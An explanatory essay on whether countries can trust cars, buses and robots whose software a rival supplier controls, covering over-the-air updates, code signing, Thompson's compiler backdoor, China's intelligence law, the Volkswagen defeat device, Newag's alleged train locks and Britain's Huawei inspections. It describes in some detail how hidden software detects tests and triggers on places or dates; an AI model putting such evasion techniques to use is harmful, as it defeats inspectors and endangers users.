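# Trusting autonomous vehicles and robots whose software comes from a geopolitical rival

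## What it means to trust a machine whose software a rival controls

Cars, buses, drones and robots increasingly run on software that their makers can change after the sale. This usually suits everyone, because the maker can fix faults or add features without the owner visiting a workshop. It becomes a national security concern when the machine comes from a rival supplier, a company that could have to obey a government the buyer's country regards as an adversary. American officials worry about Chinese cars for this reason, and Chinese officials have worried about Teslas. The concern is broader than the older one about phones and telephone networks, because a car or robot can be used to hurt people and block roads as well as to eavesdrop.

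### One car, from camera to server and back

When a new electric car holds its lane on the motorway while the driver watches the road, its cameras and radar measure the surroundings many times a second. The driving computer uses those measurements to estimate where the lane markings and other vehicles are, then issues a command, such as a small turn of the wheel to the left. The command travels over the car's internal network, which links the small computers that run the steering, brakes, door locks and battery. The steering computer receives the command and drives a motor, and none of these steps needs an internet connection.

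The same network also reaches the telematics unit, the onboard computer and modem that connect a vehicle to its maker's servers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), the Commerce Department rule on connected vehicles, describes how the unit collects readings from the GPS receiver, the motion sensors, the battery and other control computers, converts them into radio signals and transmits them. Some cars also have cabin cameras that recognize the driver's face and microphones that pick up voice commands. The maker's engineers can use the data to diagnose faults and improve the driving software. The maker then sends the improved version to the car by radio network, which is called an over-the-air update. After the update, the driving computer may turn the same camera image into a slightly different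 command.

A buyer who distrusts the maker has three things to fear in this loop. The software may arrive with hidden behavior that stays dormant until an input, place, date or signal triggers it. The telematics unit may be used to exfiltrate data, which means sending it out of the machine without the owner's knowledge or permission. Or a later update may make a car dangerous that was safe when it arrived. The Bureau gives the example of an update that changes what the driving software sends to the computer that controls the car's body, so that a door opens while the car is moving.

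An inspection covers only the software version that was tested, and any update can make it out of date. A laboratory could take a car apart for six months and find nothing wrong, but the maker may replace the software the following week. A patient attacker would leave the car clean at delivery, when inspectors are looking, and send the harmful code later. The maker can also identify individual cars over the network, so it could send one version to the inspectors' car and a different one to a minister's. Refusing all updates is a poor solution because it would also block fixes for security flaws.

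### Who is driving

The harm bad software can do on the road depends partly on how much of the driving it does. The usual scale comes from SAE International, an engineering body that writes vehicle standards. Its chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), sets out six levels, given here with the chart's own examples.

| Level | Who drives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The human; software only warns or steps in for a moment | Blind spot warning, automatic emergency braking |
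| 1 | The human; software steers or controls speed | Lane centering or adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | The human; software steers and controls speed together | Lane centering with adaptive cruise control |
| 3 | The software, in some conditions; the human must take over on request | Traffic jam chauffeur |
| 4 | The software, in some conditions; it never needs the human to take over | Local driverless taxi |
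| 5 | The software, everywhere and in all conditions | As Level 4, without the limits |

The most important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. Levels 0 to 2 are driver assistance: software may steer, brake or accelerate, but a human remains responsible for supervising and, in SAE's wording, is driving even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, a carmakers' guide, adds that a Level 2 driver must be ready to take control with or without a warning. From Level 3 up, the car has an automated driving system, which is hardware and software that can do the whole driving task for a sustained period, at least in some conditions. In SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the full standard behind the chart, the scale of automation excludes features that only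 warn the driver.

In the lane-keeping car, which is at Level 2, an alert driver can brake when the software does something odd, as long as the brakes still respond. A Level 4 taxi may have no pedals. But a lower level doesn't necessarily make a vehicle less exposed to its maker. A Level 0 car with a modem can report its position all day, and a maker with remote access to its battery controls might be able to stop it from starting.

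### Flaws, maintenance channels and backdoors

When a news report describes a "way in" to a vehicle, it may mean any of three things. One is an accidental flaw, a mistake in design or programming. In one case the Bureau cites, security researchers exploited a flaw that nobody had planted. They disturbed the voltage of a processor in a car's connectivity system, which let them install their own software. They unlocked acceleration and heated-seat features, reached private user data and extracted the credential that identified the car to its maker's internal network.

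A maintenance channel is access that the maker built on purpose, usually for diagnosis and updates. The Norwegian operator Ruter found one in a Chinese electric bus, according to the Associated Press' *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025). A backdoor is a function deliberately hidden from the owner that gives someone else access or control.

A flaw that lets an attacker run code on the telematics unit gives the attacker much of what a backdoor would. It is also deniable, because a planted flaw can look exactly like an honest mistake. Public debate tends to focus on backdoors because only a backdoor shows bad intent. Chinese regulations from 2021 require companies, including makers of automotive systems, to report security flaws to the authorities upon discovery and, according to the Bureau, before patching them. The Bureau infers that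 this gives the state a stock of flaws it can exploit. The reporting requirement is in the published regulations, but how far state hackers use the reports is an inference.

The maintenance channel is the most convenient of all, because it already works and nobody has to break into anything. Makers protect it with digital signatures. The maker keeps a secret number, called the private key, and each car carries a matching public key. Before releasing an update, the maker computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with the private key. When the update arrives, the car recomputes the fingerprint and uses the public key to check that the signature matches. The check fails if anyone has altered the file on the way, and nobody without the private key can feasibly make a signature that passes.

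Checking an update's signature protects well against a criminal who intercepts the connection, but not against the maker or a government that can order the maker to sign. A valid signature shows where an update came from and that it arrived intact, not whether it is harmful. The buyer could insist on holding a second key, so that the car installs only updates signed by both parties. But the buyer's engineers would then have to judge each update before signing it, and they would need some way of knowing what is in it.

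### Why reading the source code may not be enough

The obvious way to check a car's software is to read its source code, which programmers write and a trained person can follow. The car's processor executes a binary, which another program, the compiler, translates from the source, so inspectors who read only the source have not examined the code that the car runs.

In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed that a program can contain malicious code that appears nowhere in its source code. He altered a compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it inserted code that accepted an extra password of his choosing. The login program's source stayed clean, but the alteration was visible in the compiler's source, so he added a second one that made the compiler insert both alterations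 whenever it compiled itself. Thompson compiled this version once, installed the result as the official compiler and deleted the alterations from the source. From then on, clean source produced a corrupt compiler, which produced a corrupt login program, with "no trace in source anywhere."

An inspector of car software therefore needs at least binary equivalence, which means proof that the program running on the machine came from the source code that inspectors read. Thompson's trick shows that even this is not always enough. If the inspectors rebuild the program with the supplier's compiler and get a perfect match, both copies may carry the same hidden code. Thompson added that the trick would also work at lower levels, down to the microcode inside a processor, where it would be almost impossible to detect. A supplier with bad intentions would seldom need this trick, because it could hand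 over one set of source code and ship a binary made from another.

Thompson concluded that you cannot trust code you did not totally create yourself. Taken literally, this rules out every car on the market, since no carmaker writes all of its own compilers and microcode. In the lecture's subtitle he offers a more usable version, that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more.

Driving software is even harder to inspect. Much of it consists of neural networks, whose behavior depends on a vast number of numerical settings learned in training. Inspectors with full access would see these settings but no text explaining what they do. The Bureau of Industry and Security points out that no single line of code in a modern system dictates its response to a given scenario, and that even a carmaker that buys such a system probably does not know everything that went into its training.

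### Who could give the order

An attack may be unlikely even if the buyer cannot rule it out. The threat depends on whether the supplier is capable of an attack, whether a government can compel it to carry one out, whether that government has a motive, and what the supplier would lose if caught. Capability is easy to judge, because any company that holds the signing keys for a connected car has considerable capability, whether its head office is in Shenzhen, Stuttgart or Texas.

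Most of the argument about compulsion concerns one statute, the Chinese National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic* (2017). Article 7 obliges any organization or citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies require that help, and Article 10 has them work at home and abroad. Under Article 28, people who obstruct lawful intelligence work risk up to fifteen days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime. However, Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect human rights and the legitimate interests of individuals and organizations, Article 19 forbids officials to exceed their powers, and Article 27 lets people report officials who do.

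Murray Scot Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, gave little weight to those limits. Earlier Chinese security laws mostly required citizens to guard against spies, but this one, he argued, creates duties to help China's own. It does not define "intelligence", distinguish obstructing officials from merely failing to assist them, give an explicit right to refuse, or provide a procedure for suspending an improper demand. Tanner did think the law had been softened in one respect, since a May 2017 draft listed enterprises among those who must help and the final text lists only organizations and citizens. Hanna Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for the Swedish National China Centre, draws the opposite conclusion from that deletion, that the drafters appear to have chosen the general word "organizations" so that no kind of organization would be exempt.

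For a foreign buyer, the most important dispute is over whether Chinese intelligence law applies to Chinese companies' business abroad. Beijing maintains, the Financial Times reported in 2019, that Chinese companies abroad must strictly follow local law and that Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, has no duty to gather intelligence in its overseas business. Huawei commissioned a 37-page opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun to dispel such concerns and submitted it to American regulators. It also cited a review by the law firm Clifford Chance as independent legal opinion, but Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* points out that the review carried a disclaimer that it should not be taken as an opinion on Chinese law. Some of the foreign analysis also has a weak basis. The Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling states that its *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese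 and non-Chinese Entities* (2019) rests on a literal reading of an English version of the law.

Carlsson believes that the law covers foreign companies' operations inside China but not their parent companies abroad, and that it does not exempt Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. A parent company in China could therefore instruct a subsidiary in Europe to cooperate, even if this would break European law.

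She also thinks the wording matters less than the lawyers' dispute suggests. The duty to help the security services existed before 2017 and rests on who holds power in China, where a company has few means of resisting the party-state. The Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* likewise places the law within a longer trend of making everyone responsible for state security. This seems right, and it weakens both sides' arguments from Article 7. If a company could not refuse in any case, a legal opinion that Article 7 stops at the border offers little reassurance. Nor is Article 7 evidence that anyone has ever ordered a carmaker to do anything. The article also covers some feared orders more clearly than others. A demand for location data is plainly intelligence work, while an order to disable ten thousand cars is harder to classify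 that way, though the Bureau notes that China has other security laws to draw on.

American companies also receive secret government demands, but the difference, Tanner stresses, is that they can challenge them in federal court and that many have. A buyer in Beijing might reasonably find this less reassuring than one in Ottawa.

A rival's motive depends on the kind of harm. A government can quietly collect location data for years. Stopping a fleet is conspicuous and would probably work only once, because buyers everywhere would then disconnect whatever they could, so it is suited to a war or the brink of one. Gabriel Lim adds in *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary published by RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, that the mere threat of mass sabotage might be enough to coerce a country. When the US government drafted its rule, one commenter called the dangers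 hypothetical and argued that Chinese and Russian companies have every incentive to avoid provoking a conflict. The Bureau conceded that many of the risks are forward-looking, but answered that the strategic benefit of acting might outweigh the harm.

Manufacturers have a commercial reason not to sabotage their vehicles. Yutong, which made the bus that Ruter tested, has about 110,000 buses in 130 countries by Lim's figures, and proof of sabotage in one of them would endanger the rest of that business. Suspicion alone already hurts Chinese companies. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues that the 2017 law led other countries to scrutinize Chinese companies in general. The threat of lost business deters the company, but the order to sabotage would come from the state, and a government on the brink of war might well sacrifice a bus maker's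 export sales.

### Judging the product or judging the supplier

People who agree on everything so far can still disagree about where to start. One approach is to judge the product by test results. Every maker faces the same tests, a Chinese car that passes is as welcome as a German one, and a government that wants to exclude a supplier has to show what is wrong with its products. Testing also catches ordinary flaws, which are just as dangerous in products from friendly countries. However, the tests cover only the current version of the software, and the fear is about a later one.

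The other approach judges the supplier by who can command it. This covers future updates and doesn't require anyone to find malicious behavior hidden in a neural network. But an honest company has almost no way to clear itself, because the objection is to an order that nobody has given yet. Thompson's advice to trust the people who wrote the software helps little here, because trustworthy programmers may work for a company that cannot refuse such an order.

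Software from a friendly country is not necessarily safe either. Russian intelligence used a software update from SolarWinds, an American company that no rival government could command, to deliver malware to more than 18,000 users by the Bureau of Industry and Security's count, including nine US government agencies.

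## Suppliers that have used hidden or remote functions

SolarWinds was a victim, but several companies have misused their own position as suppliers or face credible accusations of doing so. Most of them are not Chinese, and none is known to have acted on a government's orders. Their cases still show a buyer worried about a rival supplier how a maker hides a function, how it gets caught and what it loses afterward.

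### Volkswagen's emissions software

Before a car goes on sale, regulators measure its exhaust in a laboratory. The car runs on a dynamometer, a set of rollers, while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The pattern is public so that every maker faces the same test, but every maker therefore knows in advance what the car's sensors will register during the test.

Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, at up to 40 times the legal limit. The motive was commercial. Diesel engines produce more of these gases than gasoline engines. According to UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used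 to Cheat Emissions Tests*, the engine computer must sometimes give up performance or efficiency to keep them down.

Volkswagen's software recognized emissions tests from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the EPA violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. A car on rollers can speed up and slow down for twenty minutes with its steering wheel straight, which hardly ever happens on a road. The software also checked the distance covered against upper and lower limits stored for each moment of each standard test. A car that stayed within those limits was almost certainly on rollers.

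Road tests exposed Volkswagen's deception. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars with portable exhaust analyzers on board. In their results, published in 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides on the road and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens passed the laboratory test. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators held back approval of its 2016 models. The California Air Resources Board's announcement, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, covers four-cylinder diesels from model years 2009 to 2015, so the software had gone undetected in official testing for about six years.

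The Volkswagen case also shows that a company can use a later update to improve a hidden function. According to the statement of facts Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty in an American court in 2017, its engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust hardware. They added the steering-wheel check to help the software distinguish road driving from a test. Workshops installed it in customers' cars through software updates, which the company described to regulators and customers as improvements. The updates were authentic, so checking their signatures would have found nothing wrong.

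In *How They Did It* (2017), Contag, Li and colleagues examined the finished engine programs without Volkswagen's source code. They wrote a tool that searched about 900 programs for the comparison of distance and time. It found a potential defeat device, the legal term for such software, in more than 400 of them, spanning eight years. They also found a cruder version in a Fiat 500X, which ran the full emissions controls for only the first 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, about as long as many official tests. Fiat Chrysler denied cheating.

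This shows that outsiders can find hidden behavior in a finished program, which is encouraging for inspectors. But Contag and colleagues knew what to look for because Volkswagen had already confessed, and their tool could recognize only variants of a known trick. According to UC San Diego, carmakers enabled the code by entering particular parameters, so the same program could be harmless in one car and cheat on emissions tests in another. An inspector would have to check each model's settings as well as the code. Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers, concluded that dynamometer testing is no longer enough.

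Road tests later showed that other makers' diesel cars, like Volkswagen's, polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. Britain, Germany and France tested almost 150 diesel models in real driving, and about 90 percent exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, on average more than sixfold, according to a University of Michigan article. Most of the makers had not hidden anything. They argued that their software fell under legal exemptions, which let a car reduce its emissions controls in some driving conditions. It is therefore hard to say how many companies cheated, but passing the laboratory test was poor evidence of a car's emissions on the road.

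### Newag's trains

The Polish train maker Newag is accused of programming its trains to break down in competitors' workshops. Newag denies it, and the dispute is still in court.

Much of the timeline comes from Newag's own white paper, *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* ("Is the Polish railway safe?", 2025). In 2017 Newag delivered 11 Impuls trains to Koleje Dolnośląskie, the railway operator of Lower Silesia. In 2021 the trains needed a major overhaul, and the operator invited bids. Newag lost to SPS, an independent workshop, and complains that the operator decided on price alone. SPS signed the contract in September 2021 and had 60 working days for each train. Seven months later SPS could not get the trains to start, and the operator asked Newag for help.

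Railway Technology reports that four trains would not start. RAILTARGET reports that Newag attributed the blockage to a "safety system", but the 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention one. SPS faced a penalty of several thousand złoty for each day of delay, so it hired Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers. They got the first train running just before the operator could have cancelled the contract, then spent several months working out why it had stopped.

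The researchers had no source code, so they copied the program from the train's control computer and reverse engineered it, working back from the processor's instructions to the logic. Their work was roughly what Newag lists as their offences: swapping computers between trains, breaking technical protections and decompiling the code. They found that some pairs of numbers in the program were the GPS coordinates of workshops that could service the trains.

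In December 2023 three members of the group presented their findings at a hackers' congress in Hamburg. They reported several conditions, which differed from train to train:

- **Place and time.** A train that stood for at least ten days inside the marked area of a competitor's workshop would not start again.
- **Idle time.** In some versions a long enough standstill locked the train wherever it was.
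- **Parts.** Replacing certain components also locked the train.
- **Date.** One train was programmed to report a compressor failure from 21 November 2021, although nothing was wrong with the compressor.

The date condition contained a mistake. The program checked the day, month and year separately, requiring a day of at least 21, a month of at least 11 and a year of at least 2021. In January 2022 the month was 1, so the condition was false and the fault could not appear again until that November. The researchers also found an undocumented sequence of buttons in the driver's cab that released a locked train.

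These conditions show how little an ordinary acceptance test would reveal. A buyer who takes delivery of a train drives it, brakes it and opens its doors, but has no reason to park it at one particular workshop for ten days. (The experiments on hidden triggers, told later, put numbers on this problem.)

Newag denies building in anything meant to cause failures or to stop competitors from servicing its trains. It argues that maintenance makes up only about 5 percent of its business, while breakdowns would damage the reputation on which its sales of new trains depend. It blames SPS for taking on work without the necessary software or licenses, and says it is not responsible for "anomalies" caused by people who tampered with the controls. It also accuses SPS of fitting unsuitable wheels and brake discs to other trains.

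Some of this is plausible, since SPS did lack the software, and both SPS and the researchers it paid had an interest in blaming Newag. But tampering by the researchers cannot explain the original failures, because the trains were already failing to start before SPS turned to them. Incompetence at SPS could explain why a train didn't start, but not why its program contained the coordinates of workshops. Newag would need to give an innocent reason for those coordinates or prove that the researchers invented them. A court-appointed expert could probably settle the matter by reading the program from a train that neither side had touched.

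The two sides are fighting largely over whether anyone had the right to inspect the software. Newag argues that only a lawful holder of the software may decompile it, and that the hackers, SPS and the operator were not lawful holders because the operator had never bought a license for the control software. If the courts agree, a public railway could own a train for years and have no right to find out why it will not start. A buyer who wants to inspect a foreign vehicle's software would be wise to secure that right in the purchase contract.

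Newag reported the affair to Poland's internal security agency and military counterintelligence in April 2023, and sued in 2024. Krechetov and Savenkova report in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* that the Warsaw suit against SPS and Dragon Sector alleges defamation and copyright infringement and seeks €1.37 million, and that SPS was preparing a counterclaim for an apology and damages. An online account of the first hearing, *Dziś rusza sprawa firmy kolejowej Newag przeciw hakerom z Dragon Sektor*, says Newag accused the researchers of modifying the trains' software, which they firmly deny. According to Newag, the competition authority declined to open a case in 2022 because it considered the complaint a civil matter. By July 2024 both the authority and prosecutors were involved.

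As far as public reports show, no court had decided who was right by early December 2026. In its accounts for 2025, signed on 24 April 2026, Newag (2026) describes lawsuits over an agent's commission, a component supplier and an old land title, but not the one against SPS. The omission is weak evidence about the merits of the case, though it suggests the company does not expect to pay much.

These cases also bear on the previous section's argument that fear of losing customers deters a maker from sabotage. Newag's earnings per share rose from 2.73 złoty in 2024 to 7.92 in 2025. In January 2026 the province of Małopolska and its railway ordered seven more trains, with maintenance by Newag, for 311 million złoty, and in February the province of Silesia added four trains to an earlier order. This is limited evidence, because nobody has proved the accusation against Newag and buyers of Polish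 trains have few makers to choose from. Volkswagen, which did confess, paid more than €30 billion in fines, settlements and repairs, and is still one of the world's largest carmakers. The threat of losing business does seem to deter makers, but less than one might expect, especially where customers have few alternatives.

### Tractors and solar inverters

Volkswagen used hidden conditions that worked without contact with the maker, as did Newag if the accusation is true. In the next two cases, the machines stopped because of a control that worked over a network or at least depended on the supplier's permission.

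In the spring of 2022, Russian troops occupying the Ukrainian city of Melitopol emptied a John Deere farm machinery dealership. CNN reported that May that they took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million and drove some of them more than a thousand kilometers to Chechnya. The dealer's staff could track them because the machines transmitted their GPS positions. The combine harvesters would not start in their new location because someone had locked them remotely.

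Most people outside Russia were pleased, and the lock did what an anti-theft device should do. But its use showed that somebody connected with an American manufacturer could disable farm machinery deep inside Russia during a war. A Russian official could reasonably draw the same conclusion about American machinery that an American official draws about Chinese cars.

The public evidence for the story is thin and comes mainly from one unnamed businessman in the area. CNN did not establish whether the dealer or Deere itself sent the command. It is also unclear whether the machines stayed locked. The same businessman said that the thieves had found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock, and that the machines would be worth something as spare parts anyway. That August, an Australian researcher who calls himself Sick Codes demonstrated at a hackers' conference in Las Vegas that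 he could take over a Deere tractor's display computer, although he needed physical access to it.

The other case involves Deye, a Chinese company in Ningbo that makes inverters, which convert the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that a house uses. In November 2024, some Deye inverters in the United States and several other countries stopped working. Their screens showed a message that the owner was not allowed to use the device in that country and should contact the supplier. Sol-Ark, an American company, sells Deye-built inverters under its own name in the United States, but the affected owners had bought Deye-branded ones through other channels.

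The commercial motive is fairly clear, since a manufacturer that gives one company the exclusive right to sell in a market has reason to keep out cheaper imports of the same product. Accounts of what happened differ. Reuters reported in May 2025, citing three people familiar with the matter, that the inverters "were disabled from China" and that the incident led to a dispute between Deye and Sol-Ark. In other accounts, the dispute came first. Deye reportedly said that nobody had pressed a switch and that the devices had automatically checked whether they were authorized for the region. Sol-Ark would not discuss its relations with its suppliers, and Reuters could not find out how many inverters had stopped working.

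It makes little difference to the owner whether an employee in Ningbo sent a command or the inverter applied a rule that Deye had written in advance. Either way, a manufacturer on another continent could disable a product that people had paid for and relied on, without going to court. The difference matters more to a security service, because cutting the internet connection would block a live command but might not stop a rule already stored in the device. Some devices also will not work if they cannot reach the server that confirms their authorization.

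| Case | Who controlled the function | Apparent reason | Still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen, exposed 2015 | The maker | Passing emissions tests without the cost of meeting them on the road | Little; the company pleaded guilty |
| Newag, reported 2023 | The maker, according to Dragon Sector | Keeping maintenance work from competitors | Whether Newag wrote the locks, and why |
| John Deere, 2022 | The dealer or the maker | Making stolen machines useless in wartime | Who sent the command and whether it held |
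| Deye, 2024 | The maker | Keeping unauthorized imports out of a market | Live command or automatic rule; number affected |

### Looking for a case ordered by a state

As of early December 2026, no government is publicly known to have ordered a manufacturer to sabotage civilian vehicles it had sold abroad. The closest possible case occurred in Russia in late 2025, when hundreds of Porsches reportedly would not start after their satellite anti-theft units lost their connection. A Russian dealer group said the failure might have been deliberate, but nobody has produced evidence that it was, and a technical fault would look the same to the owners.

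Governments have, however, used suppliers against foreign customers in other industries. From 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than a hundred countries. They rigged the machines so that they could read the customers' messages. This stayed mostly secret until journalists published the agencies' internal histories in 2020. Israel set up front companies to sell pagers containing explosives to the militant group Hezbollah, and in September 2024 thousands of the pagers exploded in Lebanon. The pagers and the booby-trapped radios that exploded the next day killed dozens of people, including children, and wounded thousands.

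A state can also use a supplier's channel to its customers without the supplier's consent, as Russia did with SolarWinds. An hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers entered the management network of the American satellite company Viasat and sent commands that wiped tens of thousands of modems across Europe. The Ukrainian military used the service, but the attack also cut off remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Any channel that lets a carmaker reach all of its cars at once would be similarly useful to an attacker.

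I think the lack of a case involving vehicles should give buyers some comfort. Even with Yutong, nobody has shown that the company ever misused the remote access that Ruter found in its bus. Millions of connected cars, many of them Chinese, have been on the road for years, and a government that used this kind of access casually would probably have left traces. But years of peaceful operation are weak evidence about what would happen in a crisis, and even weaker evidence about spying, since Crypto AG's customers kept buying for decades.

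## Huawei's 5G equipment in Britain: inspection, then removal

If a supplier's clean record proves little, a buyer can inspect its products instead. Britain began inspecting Huawei's equipment in 2010, and no other government has publicly gone as far in checking software from a supplier in a rival country. The inspectors had security clearances, the source code and Huawei's cooperation. Eight years later, they still could not be sure that British networks were running the code they had read.

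British operators already used a lot of Huawei equipment by the time 5G arrived. BT told a UK Parliament committee that Huawei supplied about two-thirds of its 4G radio access network, the masts and base stations that phones connect to. Huawei had also supplied BT's 4G core, the central computers that identify subscribers and route their traffic. Huawei supplied about a third of Vodafone's radio network.

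### An inspection centre that Huawei owned

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010, under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei owned and paid for the centre. Priezkalns, a telecoms risk consultant, argues that Huawei accepted the arrangement because it hoped to profit as a dominant supplier to rich countries.

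The centre had only about 40 staff. They had to pass Developed Vetting, the clearance Britain requires of its intelligence staff. New recruits worked under escort until they passed, usually for six months. Three recruits failed and had to leave, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018*. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, led the appointment of senior managers.

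Inspectors on the payroll of the company they inspect have a conflict of interest. The government set up the Oversight Board in 2014 to deal with it. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, chaired the Board. A Huawei executive was deputy chair, and BT and Vodafone had seats. Members tried to reach consensus, but GCHQ had the final say. The government also paid for a yearly audit, in which Ernst & Young checked whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre's budget, hiring or choice of work. The auditors found mostly small lapses. In 2019, for example, Huawei was late with 5 of 30 hardware deliveries, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). It also saw reports of low-impact flaws three times before the NCSC or the operators did.

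The inspectors worked in a secure building that Huawei had approved for holding all of its source code. They read the code, scanned it with tools they had written and tested the equipment in replicas of the operators' networks. In 2019 they evaluated 42 individual products and four combinations of products as operators used them. They aimed to examine every relevant product at least once every two years.

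When the evaluation centre found a flaw, it told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. This was risky if Huawei was itself the suspected attacker, because it could exploit the flaw before it was repaired, but only Huawei could repair its products. As a compromise, the centre could withhold details of a nationally significant flaw from Huawei until British operators had protected themselves, and it did so in 2019.

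### Matching the source code to the running program

Before they could rely on what they had read, the inspectors needed to establish binary equivalence. In principle the check is simple:

1. The supplier hands over the complete source code, along with the compiler, the other build tools and their settings.
2. The inspectors install the tools on a clean computer and build the program themselves.
3. They compare the result with the program that the supplier released to its customers.
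4. They trace each difference to a harmless cause, such as a date stamp or a folder name that the compiler wrote into the file.
5. They confirm that the equipment in the network is running the released program and not some other version.

The centre first tried this in 2011 but got no further than the handover of the code, because staff at Huawei's headquarters had been extracting only the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered it during 2017. All the new packages contained more code than the old ones, so the inspectors had been reading incomplete code for about six years. The Board does not accuse Huawei of concealment, but a supplier that wanted to hide code could probably have done so in the same way.

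The inspectors then had trouble rebuilding Huawei's products. The NCSC and the centre had the company start with four products. By 2018 the inspectors could reliably rebuild one, a piece of broadband equipment, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on other software that its network did not have.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) blames Huawei's build process. The computers that built the products still held old source code and the remains of earlier builds. Engineers had installed the same tools several times, and many were long out of support. Components with the same version number had different contents. The biggest obstacle to the comparison was that some compilers were non-deterministic, meaning they could turn the same source code into a slightly different program each time.

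A non-deterministic compiler ruins the check because a mismatch is no longer evidence of tampering. A backdoor may need only a few altered instructions. If two builds differ in thousands of places even without tampering, inspectors have to explain every difference to rule out a backdoor. A perfect match would have made this work unnecessary, but Huawei's tools could not produce one.

In its 2019 report, the Board doubted that it was worth continuing until Huawei had redesigned its build process from scratch. The centre still verified eight builds that year, and Huawei promised equivalence for every network product it sold in Britain from December 2020. So the check can work on very large programs if the supplier makes the effort. The NCSC doubted that the improvement would last, because Huawei was still matching the builds as a special project for Britain rather than as a normal part of releasing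 software.

Even a match would have shown only that the inspectors were reading the right code. As the Board pointed out, it would not have assured anyone that the code was secure. It also would not have ruled out a corrupted compiler of the kind Ken Thompson described.

### What the inspectors found in the code

The code itself was poor. In one version of the software for Huawei's 4G base station, the inspectors found 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a free software library that encrypts connections, in four different versions, along with 304 partial copies. OpenSSL handles data from outside, so when somebody discovers a flaw in it, every affected copy needs a repair. With so many copies, some will almost certainly be missed. Huawei cut the number of complete copies to six in a later version, which still appeared to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

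The inspectors also looked at how the base station copied data in memory. A safe copying function checks that the data will fit, while an unsafe one may overwrite adjacent memory, which attackers can exploit to run their own code. Huawei's internal rules required the safe kind, but about 11 percent of the direct calls to one common type of copying function were unsafe. In some places, programmers had given the unsafe function a name that began with "SAFE". The Board thought some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it. They were probably trying to pass their own company's checks, but the names would also mislead a foreign inspector who skimmed the code.

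Many circuit boards ran an old operating system that was about to go out of normal support. All programs on it shared the same memory, so a flaw in one could expose everything else. By the end of 2020, Huawei and the operators had fixed about half of the affected boards, and another 23 percent had reached the end of their supported life, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021).

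The HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report*, covering 2014–15, concluded that Britain had sufficiently mitigated the risks from Huawei. In 2018 the Board could provide only "limited assurance" of this, and it kept that verdict in 2019 and 2020. Its complaint was that Huawei's engineering was too disorderly for anyone to promise that the risks would remain manageable, though in 2020 it said that British networks were no more vulnerable than the year before. Huawei pledged $2 billion over five years to improve its engineering, but the NCSC never saw a spending plan it considered credible.

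The NCSC attributed the defects to a lack of basic engineering competence and did not believe that they resulted from Chinese state interference. The Board's 2019 report did not confirm that Huawei's technology was free of backdoors, although Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, said that it did (Huawei, 2019). The Board could not have confirmed this while it was unsure which code the equipment was running.

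The inspection is still some evidence in Huawei's favor. Security-cleared specialists spent years examining the company's code, reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems in 2018 alone, and attributed none of them to the Chinese state. But an attacker who could choose from that many accidental flaws would have little need to plant one. It is also hard to say how much worse Huawei was than its rivals, because Britain had no comparable centre for Sweden's Ericsson or Finland's Nokia.

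### From a cap to a ban

On 28 January 2020 the British government decided to let Huawei stay in the country's 5G networks, with restrictions. Operators had to keep "high-risk vendors" out of the network core and away from sensitive sites such as military bases, and to limit them to 35 percent of the rest of the network. Officials reasoned that a compromised base station would be much easier to contain than a compromised core. But in 2018 Mike Burgess, then head of Australia's signals intelligence agency, had argued that the distinction between core and edge breaks down in 5G, because sensitive functions move outward toward the masts.

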